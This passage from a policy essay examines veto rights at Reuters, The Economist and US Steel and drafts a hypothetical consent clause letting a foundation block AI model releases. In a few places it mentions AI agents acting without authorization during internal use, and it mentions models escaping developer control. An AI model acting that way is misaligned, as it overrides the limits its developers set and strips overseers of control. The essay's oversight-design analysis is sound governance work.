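In 2007 the trustees faced a harder case when Thomson, a Canadian information group, offered to buy Reuters. The deal would give the Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, a majority of the combined business. The trustees agreed to the takeover even though the first of the Reuters principles says that Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction."

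Ellemann-Jensen explained that another principle required Reuters to have the resources to remain a leading news business, and it no longer had them. "We could have said no," he said, but Reuters would then have continued "down the drain." In return for their support, the trustees obtained a promise that the principles would cover the whole combined group. Woodbridge also agreed to use its votes to support the principles, and the old limit would apply again if its stake fell to 35 percent or less. According to a securities filing on Thomson Reuters' website, Woodbridge and the Thomson family hold about 71 percent, so the limit is unlikely to apply again soon.

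A young journalist in Beijing later asked Ellemann-Jensen how staff could be sure that the trustees would not break the principle again. Ellemann-Jensen called it "a damned good question." The takeover may well have saved Reuters, but it also shows that trustees who would never accept a bribe can still set aside a principle, because a failing company cannot carry out the mission they are protecting. The managers of an AI developer that was running out of money could make the same argument to a safety trust, and they might even be right that a more careless company would take its place.

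The trustees had another chance to bargain in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55 percent of its financial data business to funds managed by Blackstone, a private equity firm. The Baron's *Trust Principles* (2018) reported that they supported the sale and agreed to two changes to the principles. The data business signed a 30-year contract to buy Reuters news, and the trustees gained a new veto over any sale of Reuters News or other material transaction involving it. So the trustees traded their support for benefits to the news service rather than to themselves.

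None of these powers lets the trustees stop Reuters from publishing a story or launching a product. The trustees have long debated whether Breakingviews, Reuters' opinion service, is compatible with freedom from bias, and Ellemann-Jensen said they had reached no conclusion. Trustees who meet at least twice a year can deal with a takeover, which happens rarely and in public, but an AI developer might launch several models between two such meetings.

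Reuters takes more care than most companies in choosing its trustees. The committee that nominates them includes two judges from the European Court of Human Rights, along with press associations, serving trustees and two company representatives. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, helped choose the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

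### The Economist's trustees

Four trustees protect the independence of The Economist, the British weekly. The company's constitution requires their approval for some actions, according to The Economist Group's *Annual report and accounts 2021*. Press Gazette reports that the trustees appoint the editor and that no shareholder can cast more than 20 percent of the votes. That cap applies even to Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company, which raised its stake to 43.4 percent about ten years ago.

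The trustees' influence was visible when Lynn Forester de Rothschild, a longtime shareholder, decided to sell her stake. A person quoted in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) said she had argued unsuccessfully for higher profit margins and larger dividends. Several rival media groups looked at the stake and came away thinking that the family and the paper wanted a passive buyer who would please the trustees and interfere little with the journalism.

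In March 2026 the Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith agreed to buy the 26.9 percent stake in The Economist, subject to approval by the trustees and board, and praised the paper's editorial independence, according to The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026). The sale closed on April 23, according to the buyer's lawyers, Slaughter and May.

There is no public sign that the trustees refused anyone, but their veto probably discouraged buyers who expected a refusal. It may also have cost the seller money, since fewer bidders usually means a lower price. Yet the company's operating profit rose 23 percent in the half year before the sale, and investors will evidently buy into a business whose most important product they cannot control, at least when it is profitable. A safety trust at an AI developer would ask investors for a larger sacrifice,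 because it could hold back the product itself, which The Economist's trustees do not do.

### The government's share in US Steel

One condition of Nippon Steel's purchase was that US Steel issue a golden share to the US government. The government cannot transfer the share and receives no dividends from it. Friedman and colleagues list what it can block, including cuts to promised investment, moving production or jobs abroad, buying competing American businesses, and certain decisions to close or idle plants. While Trump is president, he or someone he designates decides whether to consent. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce Departments decide, according to S&P Global.

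Within three months, the government threatened to use its golden share. In September 2025, US Steel told about 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there in November but keep paying them. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the chief executive and said Trump would use the share. US Steel changed its plans within days. The Associated Press's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025) reports that the White House confirmed the threat and the company declined to discuss it.

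U. S. Steel (2026) announced in March that it had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City and hired about 400 people, and attributed both to customer demand. If demand was already recovering, the plant might have survived without the veto. The government's protection for the plant ends in 2027, eight years earlier than for the company's other plants.

This veto forced US Steel to keep doing something it wanted to stop. A government with a similar veto over withdrawing AI models could keep a dangerous model on the market because the army or an important industry depended on it. A safety veto held by a government should therefore cover only launches.

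How a government uses a veto also depends on who is in office. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), the president delegated his powers under the share to the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade. The department has good reason to care about steel plants, but a similar official with a veto over AI releases might see delaying an American model mainly as helping China. A later president could appoint someone who refused every launch, or could use the veto to punish a company that had criticized the government.

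### Giving the veto to an evaluator

An outside evaluator, an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, understands the evidence better than most trustees would. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator and can replace it, the evaluator might be reluctant to block a release, because it could lose its income and its access to new models. It might instead be too cautious, since people would blame it for approving a model that caused a disaster but would rarely notice the benefits lost when it blocked a harmless one.

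The developer could commit to several years of fees in advance and give up the right to dismiss the evaluator without cause. That would make the evaluator less financially dependent on the developer, but evaluators are experts in measuring what a model can do, not in deciding how much danger the public should accept. A trust could hold the veto and make that decision using the evaluator's findings.

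### Would the holder exploit the veto?

A veto holder can demand something in return for allowing a valuable launch, which economists call hold-up. The court cases support this objection. Fletcher wanted a payment nearly twice the size of the loan it could block, and Georgetown used its veto to help it take over Basho.

US Steel's experience suggests that other people may exploit a veto too. Labor experts interviewed for Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) thought the golden share could help the United Steelworkers union in that year's contract talks, because the company had already accepted limits on moving jobs abroad that the union would normally have to bargain for. They also thought the limits might make US Steel less willing to agree to higher wages, since it had less freedom to change its investments if the economy weakened. An AI developer's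 customers or staff might lobby the holder of a safety veto to block a launch they disliked for reasons unrelated to safety.

The best reply to the hold-up objection is to give the veto to a holder that cannot keep what it extracts. A trust that may not accept money, shares or board seats has much less reason to demand them. Reuters' trustees obtained concessions in 2018, but for the news service they were supposed to protect. It would still be hard to tell whether some demands were hold-up. If a trust asked a developer to spend $100 million on safety research before a launch, the money might do a lot of good without making that model any safer. Hold-up is therefore a strong objection to giving the veto to an investor, a partner or a government, but a weaker one to giving it to a trust.

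### What if a rival releases a similar model?

A refusal may achieve little if another developer is about to release something equally dangerous. Suppose a model would cause *H* of harm, and a rival will soon cause the same harm anyway with probability *p*. The refusal then prevents an expected (1 − *p*)*H* of harm, plus whatever the delay is worth. Leaving aside the delay, if *H* is $10 billion and *p* is 90 percent, the refusal prevents $1 billion of expected harm, which is less than the $2 billion the launch would have earned in the earlier example.

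The work can also move to a rival. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Microsoft announced that he would lead a new research lab there. Fan and Nguyen report that the employees who threatened to resign said Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and that these employees rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. If they had left, the board would have kept control of a company without most of its staff. However, firing a popular chief executive is much more provocative than holding back one model. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, some users said they would switch to Anthropic, but OpenAI kept developing later versions.

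Delay may be valuable in itself, because a few months could be enough for software companies to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. The probability *p* also depends partly on what other veto holders do. If every holder of a safety veto consents because it expects the others to, every model is released, even if all the holders would have preferred to wait.

A holder with vetoes at several developers could avoid this trap. The steelworkers' union similarly bargains with US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs at the same time. When one company settles, the other usually accepts similar terms, according to Portside. Federal competition law typically exempts labor negotiations, but a foundation that delayed launches at two rival developers could not count on that exemption.

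The displacement argument is strongest when several companies have models of nearly equal ability and one of them is sure to release its model. It is much weaker when the developer is well ahead, which is also when its model is most likely to introduce a new danger.

### Would the holder know enough to refuse?

A holder that sees only the company's own test results may not realize it should object. Ellemann-Jensen admitted that the Reuters trustees could not look into "every little corner" of a company with 60,000 employees. Lutnick could intervene at Granite City because US Steel had told 800 workers about its plans. Far fewer people need to know when a developer prepares a launch. OpenAI's directors learned only by chance that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

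Veto holders can get information by refusing consent until they receive it. The Reuters trustees have a contract that requires the company to keep them informed of material matters that affect the principles. The US government can appoint one of US Steel's directors. At OpenAI, Christiano is a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to Stokel-Walker.

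Even a veto holder that receives every document may not notice that the company never thought to run an important test. It needs its own technical staff, or an evaluator that can test the model directly, and enough time to use them. Part-time trustees without such help are especially open to this objection, which is one of the criticisms of OpenAI's committee. A developer can address the problem by paying for the staff and allowing the access. If it refuses to do either, its veto is much weaker than it appears.

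### Would managers take less care?

If someone else has the final say on safety, managers may put less effort into it themselves. They might send the trust a model whose safety they doubt and treat the trust's consent as proof that it is safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that managers working alone miss 20 percent of dangerous models. A capable trust also misses 20 percent, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the managers relax and miss 30 percent, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, which is still far below the 20 percent that managers would miss without a trust.

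Now suppose the trust catches only 20 percent. If the managers relax by the same amount, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The public would then be worse off than without the trust. The result is worse still if the trust relies on the managers' tests, because it will tend to miss the same models they do.

We have little direct evidence about how managers at AI companies respond to a veto. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's power has therefore not formally relieved management of the decision. OpenAI's researchers also raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although they could have left the problem to the committee. That is only one case, and the company was under unusual scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

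## How would a consent clause for AI releases be drafted?

Suppose Pelham AI, a fictional Delaware company, releases a new flagship model about every six months and updates it every week. A foundation has agreed to invest in exchange for a veto over releases, which it will hold through a single share of a separate class. The ten numbered terms below illustrate what the two sides might sign. They do not come from any company's documents and are not legal advice. In the terms, "the Holder" means the foundation.

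### Published proposals for a release veto

The published proposal closest to Pelham's clause is *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant. It advises AI companies to give a mission body, such as a trust, a veto attached to its own class of shares. The veto would cover listed actions, such as selling the company or releasing a model that crosses a defined risk threshold. Variant concedes, with the experience of an investor, that this would make a company harder to finance.

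*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company. Under a contract, the supervisor could stop the company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting autonomous agents work outside an isolated test environment. The proposal leaves the contract's details for later but lists what the contract must settle, including what evidence a stop requires, how long a stop lasts, and how the company can appeal. The power to stop training and releases would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed. A similar condition would protect Pelham from being the only company to wait, but if too few rivals signed, the foundation would have no veto.

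Anthropic's proposed framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a deployment. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions should have a formal power to halt the use or distribution of AI research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon.

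### Which models need consent?

> (1) A Covered Model is any model that Pelham has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all later training, or that reaches the trigger score on any test in Schedule A.

The first half of this term measures computing power. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same number. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes in the total. Counting this way would prevent Pelham from avoiding the veto by splitting the training into stages. If Pelham trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then added 3 × 10²⁵ of further training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the clause would cover the model.

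The amended text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate uses the same threshold and counting method. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

With a compute threshold, Pelham knows before training whether it will need consent. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Pelham could use a covered model's answers to train a much smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model might need only a hundredth of the computing power. The New York State Senate's original bill covered distilled models, but the amended definition does not mention them. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, as companies train ordinary models with more computing power.

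Stating the compute threshold as a number in the clause keeps the veto's coverage from changing with California law. Pelham might prefer a clause covering "any frontier model as California law defines it," but California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. If legislators raised the threshold to 10²⁷ operations, the veto would no longer cover models between the current threshold and that figure, even though the foundation hadn't agreed to the change.

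The second half of the term measures what a model can do. Schedule A might require consent if a model completes at least 40 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off. That would cover a dangerous distilled model, but Pelham would not know whether it needed consent until it had trained and tested the model. The tests also have to be good, and someone has to replace them when they become too easy for newer models.

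The clause can take its tests from company safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "critical" level for biological and chemical research, cyber operations and AI research, and according to *Not For Private Gain*, it calls for stopping further development of a model that reaches that level. The clause should copy such thresholds into its own text instead of referring to Pelham's framework, because Pelham could change that framework. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) notes that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the developer controls the thresholds, the risk reports and the executive review. SB 53 likewise lets large developers define their own thresholds and gives them 30 days to publish a material change, so Pelham could raise a threshold, launch a model the next day and publish the change weeks later.

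The parties could instead name the covered models, for example "Kestrel 4 and its successors." A list leaves little to dispute at signing, but Pelham might later claim that a renamed model with a slightly different design is not a successor. A list therefore works better alongside the other tests than in place of them.

### What counts as a release?

> (2) Neither Pelham nor any company it controls may make a Covered Model available to anyone outside Pelham, or enable anyone outside Pelham to copy the model's weights, without the Holder's prior written consent. The evaluators in Schedule B may test the model without that consent.

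This is close to SB 53's definition of "deploy," which covers letting any third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. California exempts access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Pelham's exemption is narrower and covers only listed evaluators. The foundation has to approve each new evaluator, which adds some paperwork.

A wider wording would also cover Pelham's own use of the model. Under New York's original bill, any use of a model by a company counted as deployment, unless it was reasonably necessary to train or develop the model, to evaluate it or another frontier model, or to comply with the law. The amended act dropped this definition and matches California's. With the original wording, Pelham would need the foundation's consent before its engineers could use a new model to write ordinary software. That might prevent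 some harm inside the company, but it would also subject Pelham's daily work to the veto.

### What must Pelham send the foundation?

> (3) A request for consent must describe how Pelham plans to release the model, include the safety report set out in Schedule C, and give the Holder direct access to the model. The Holder's time to respond does not begin until the request is complete.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* offers a starting point for Schedule C. It proposes that Congress ban certain government uses of AI by default and approve exceptions one at a time. The president would have to describe the system, its guardrails, the permitted and prohibited uses, the authorized users, the oversight, and the modifications allowed later. Pelham should add its test results, including failed tests and any incidents during training.

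A fixed list makes it easy to tell when the clock starts, but Pelham could leave out a serious problem that nobody had thought to list. The clause could instead require "all material facts." The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit requires this in notices of changes such as a sale of control, and an incomplete notice counts as not filed. For a model launch, this wording could lead to a dispute over whether the clock had ever started. The clause could combine the two by starting the clock when Pelham supplies everything on the fixed list, requiring Pelham to report any other material fact as soon as it learns of it, and giving the foundation extra time to consider that fact.

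SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but only "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so the summaries may appear too late to help someone decide whether to allow a launch.

### How much notice does the foundation need?

> (4) A request is valid only if the planned release is at least 24 days away. The Holder must answer within 17 days.

Suppose Pelham could send its safety report five days before a launch, and the report takes ten days to review. On launch day, the foundation would be halfway through. It could still refuse consent, but it would have to give reasons without having read half the evidence, while customers waited and Pelham's executives called the decision arbitrary. Most veto holders would give in, so the veto would be nominal.

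The notice period should therefore start from the review time and add everything else that has to happen before launch:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Review the report and test the model | 10 |
| Put questions to Pelham and get answers | 4 |
| Trustees meet and decide | 3 |
| Ask a court for an order if Pelham plans to launch despite a refusal | 7 |
| Total notice | 24 |

For a launch on October 30, Pelham has to send a complete request by October 6, 24 days earlier. Five days' notice would be 19 days too short. In general, if the review takes *R* days, questions take *Q*, the decision takes *D* and reaching a judge takes *C*, the notice period should be at least *R* + *Q* + *D* + *C*.

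The 24 days are about 13 percent of the six months between Pelham's flagship models. The delay may set Pelham back by less than 24 days, because it can prepare its marketing and sign up data centers while the foundation decides. Pelham can also launch sooner if the foundation consents early.

A fixed notice period is easy to plan around but could become too short as models grow more complex. A formula could instead set the period at, for example, 14 days plus the length of the slowest of the last three reviews, up to a maximum of 45 days. If the slowest had taken 16 days, Pelham would have to give 30 days' notice. The period would adjust to how long reviews take, but the foundation could get longer notice periods by working slowly.

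To get honest figures, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a developer publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The definition of a finished review would be fixed before the review started, so that neither side could change it. They argue that the developer should not set the reviewers' deadline. Pelham is unlikely to accept a review with no end date, but it could agree to pause the clock if the reviewers find something they cannot explain.

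Ten days may be too short for an unexpected problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorized activity in May 2026, but the company did not understand the activity's wider significance until an audit in July.

The parties must also choose whether silence counts as consent or refusal.

### Weekly updates and emergency fixes

> (5) Consent also covers later versions that Pelham releases in the same way, until one scores at least five percentage points above the approved version on a Schedule A test or has weaker safeguards. Pelham may ship an urgent safety or security fix first, except by publishing weights, if it tells the Holder within 24 hours and reruns the tests within seven days. If the results show that the fix needed consent, Pelham must request it at once.

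Under a stricter wording, every version would need its own consent. Pelham ships 52 updates a year, and a team that spends ten days on each review can finish about 36. About 16 updates would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the backlog would keep growing. Hiring a second team would prevent the backlog, but each update would still reach customers 24 days late, even if it only fixed ordinary bugs. The foundation would probably start approving updates without reading the reports, so its consent would mean less when an update was important.

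With the five-point rule, perhaps four updates a year would need a new review, taking about 40 days of the team's time. But some dangerous changes might go unreviewed, since a model can become more dangerous in a way that no listed test measures. Pelham also has to run the tests on every version, so they should be automated.

Pelham has to compare each update with the last version the foundation approved. If it compared each update with the previous week's, it could raise a score by one point a week and never need consent. If the approved version scored 40 percent, the fifth such update would score 45 percent, five points above it, and Pelham would have to request consent.

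Each consent also covers only one way of releasing the model. Otherwise Pelham could get approval for a chatbot on its own servers, where it can monitor users and fix problems, and then publish the weights under the same consent as a "later version."

The exception for emergency fixes depends on Pelham's purpose, which a company can easily misdescribe. Exempting only fixes that raise no Schedule A score would be harder to abuse, but Pelham would have to finish the tests before shipping a fix, perhaps while attackers were already using the flaw. As a compromise, the clause lets Pelham ship the fix first and test it within seven days. This doesn't apply to published weights, because Pelham could not recall them.

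### When may the foundation refuse?

> (6) The Holder may refuse only if it believes in good faith, and explains in writing, that the release would create or increase a Catastrophic Risk. It may ask for more tests or safeguards but may not accept payment for its consent.

The clause could take its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53 as it stands when the parties sign. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

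This definition would stop the foundation from blocking a model because it disliked the company's politics or prices. The definition would also exclude some serious harm. If a model helped criminals commit 200,000 separate frauds of $10,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but every single incident would be far below the threshold.

The foundation could ask instead for the right to refuse "for any reason or none." Pelham would have much less to argue about in court, and the foundation could act on a danger that the definition missed. But investors would struggle to estimate what such a veto might cost them. Variant reports that investors accept a veto over a defined list of actions more readily than an open-ended one.

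Recent deals suggest that developers will ask for a clear limit on the veto. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI financings in which founders with strong bargaining positions have narrowed investors' vetoes by adding economic thresholds. In one example, investors can block a sale of the company only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. Pelham might ask for a similar numerical limit on the safety veto, such as allowing the foundation to refuse a release only if the model fails a Schedule A test. The foundation should resist that condition, because the model may have a problem that the tests were not designed to find.

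Under the good-faith wording, a judge would ask whether the foundation honestly believed its reasons. Pelham may want the clause to require that the belief be "reasonable" as well. That would protect Pelham from an honest but foolish holder, but it would turn the case into a contest between experts, which Pelham could afford more easily than the foundation.

### What if Pelham disagrees?

> (7) If Pelham disputes a test result, an evaluator that both sides named in advance reruns the test within ten days, and the Holder then decides again within three days. Pelham may not release the model in the meantime.

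The evaluator answers a factual question, much as an expert in a joint venture might, and the foundation still decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Pelham disputes a result on the day the foundation refuses, it will have a new answer 13 days later. But a stubborn foundation can still refuse Pelham again.

Alternatively, an arbitrator could decide whether the release would create a catastrophic risk. Pelham would get a final answer from someone with no stake in the launch, but the veto would last only until the ruling, as in a joint venture. An arbitrator who knew little about AI might also give too much weight to Pelham's lost sales, which are much easier to prove than a disaster that has not happened.

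### Protecting the clause from amendment

> (8) Without the Holder's consent, Pelham may not change these terms, change the rights of the Holder's share or issue another share in its class, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, domestication, transfer or otherwise. Pelham may not choose or remove the Holder's trustees.

This term belongs in Pelham's charter. It lists many methods because Delaware judges have held that a veto over amendments does not necessarily cover a merger or a conversion. Domestication and transfer are legal ways to move a company to another jurisdiction, and Baker Donelson mentions both when describing NVCA's revised protective provisions.

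The share's name could also matter. NVCA's drafters explain that common stock whose name begins with "Class" generally counts as a separate class, with its own vote on certain charter amendments. A series within a class may have to vote with the other series. Pelham should therefore call the share Class S Common Stock and state that it is a separate class. If the parties use preferred stock instead, they should still expect to need a stockholder vote, because the drafters say a venture-backed company's board usually can't create new preferred stock by itself.

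The last sentence of the term is there because of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. Variant reports that the arrangement lasted 25 years, until Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum. Magnum decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them, even though the wording that protected the mission was still in place. The dispute is still in court.

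A complete lock also has a drawback. If the foundation's trustees became corrupt or incompetent, Pelham's stockholders could not remove the veto. Weaker wording would let a large majority of them override it. According to Variant, Anthropic's trust faces a similar risk of being overridden, because a large enough group of stockholders can rewrite its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes charter text in which one threshold is 75 percent of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares.

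If Pelham's founders and funds together held 80 percent of the votes, they could meet a 75 percent threshold whenever a refusal cost them enough money. Letting a court or a state attorney general replace bad trustees would be a better safeguard, since neither owns shares in Pelham.

### After an IPO or a merger

> (9) These terms continue after an IPO. Pelham may not merge with another company, or transfer a Covered Model to one, unless that company first accepts these terms for the model and every model built from it.

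"Built from it" should include distillation, so that the buyer cannot use Pelham's model to train a new one and release that instead. The term leaves out the buyer's other models. A large technology company might accept a veto over one product line it was buying, but almost certainly not over everything else it makes.

Even this limited term may reduce the price that Pelham's investors get. Variant warns that such a veto reduces the number of potential buyers. Pelham could ask for the veto to end five years after an IPO, unless an independent expert finds that its models still pose a catastrophic risk. Investors would then have a date to plan for. But the veto could end just as the models became more dangerous, and the parties would have to agree on an expert when they wanted opposite findings.

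State law gives the foundation only partial protection after a sale. New York's original bill would have transferred a developer's legal duties to anyone who acquired all the rights to a model, and the amended act requires a new disclosure statement when ownership changes. Neither version would bind a buyer to the foundation's veto, because the veto is a private right.

### If Pelham launches anyway

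> (10) Pelham agrees that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that a court may order Pelham to stop or withdraw a release. Pelham will not ask the Holder to post more than $10,000 in security. Pelham will store the weights so that nobody can publish them without a digital key the Holder controls.

The first two sentences of the clause rely on a judge, who may still refuse to grant an order. The digital key would help before anyone went to court. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want two keys for decisions that cannot be undone. The key would prevent a hasty or accidental upload, but Pelham's engineers would have built the system and could probably get around it. Thieves could also target the key, or the foundation could lose it.

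Alternatively, the contract could require Pelham to pay a fixed sum for breach, such as $500 million to a fund for people the model harms. As with the payment term in Leaf's contract, a court would not have to estimate damages. But if a launch would earn Pelham $2 billion, Pelham might launch anyway and pay. If the parties set a much larger sum, a court might consider it a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A payment therefore works better alongside the court order than in place of it.

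### Testing the clause on six events

The table compares what happens under Pelham's clause with what would happen if the parties had copied California's definition of "deploy," or the one in New York's original bill, into a contract that bound only Pelham. In every case, the model is over the 10²⁶ threshold.

| Event | California's wording | New York's original wording | Pelham's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
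| Public launch | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Preview for 50 customers | Needs consent, unless its main purpose is evaluation | Needs consent, unless reasonably necessary for evaluation | Needs consent, because customers are not listed evaluators |
| Weights supplied to a cloud partner | Needs consent if the partner may use or copy them; unclear if it only stores them | Much the same | Needs consent if the partner is able to copy them |
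| Use inside the company only | No consent needed | Needs consent, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation | No consent needed |
| Fine-tuned update of an approved model | Unclear whether the first consent covers it | Unclear whether the first consent covers it | Needs consent after a five-point rise or a weakening of safeguards |
| Launch by an acquirer after a merger | Probably not covered if the acquirer launches the model itself | Probably not covered if the acquirer launches the model itself | Needs consent, because the acquirer had to accept the terms |

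Pelham would be most tempted to find an exception for the preview. It could invite 50 companies to try the model, ask them for feedback and call the exercise an evaluation. Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India raised a similar question about where testing ends and release begins. Under Pelham's clause, the company's description would not matter, because only the evaluators in Schedule B are exempt. The drawback is that useful small trials would also need 24 days' notice. The foundation could offer a faster review for previews with few users and close monitoring.

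A ban on storing weights outside Pelham's own buildings would be too broad. Many developers rent the computers they train on, so such a ban could require the foundation's consent before training had finished. Pelham's clause instead requires consent if the cloud partner can copy the weights. Pelham therefore needs consent to give the partner its own copy so that it can sell access to the model, but not to store encrypted weights that the partner's staff cannot read.

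Term (5) uses test scores to determine which updates the foundation can review. The parties could instead borrow a phrase from SB 53, which requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. That flexibility makes sense in a law covering many companies, but in a private veto it would let Pelham make that decision.

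Internal use is the largest gap in Pelham's clause. New York's original wording would only partly fill it, because it mostly exempts internal training and testing, which is where the July 2026 incident began. The foundation could ask for a separate veto over giving a Covered Model's agents access to the internet or to other companies' systems. This would address the danger more directly and would be closer to the third stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but Pelham's researchers would sometimes have to wait for permission to run an experiment. It also would not prevent an agent from escaping without anyone's approval, because a veto only applies to decisions that people make.

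A right to information would burden Pelham much less. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If Pelham is large enough to be covered, it could send the foundation the same summaries with almost no extra work. The foundation could then ask about any problem in them when Pelham next asked it to consent to a release.
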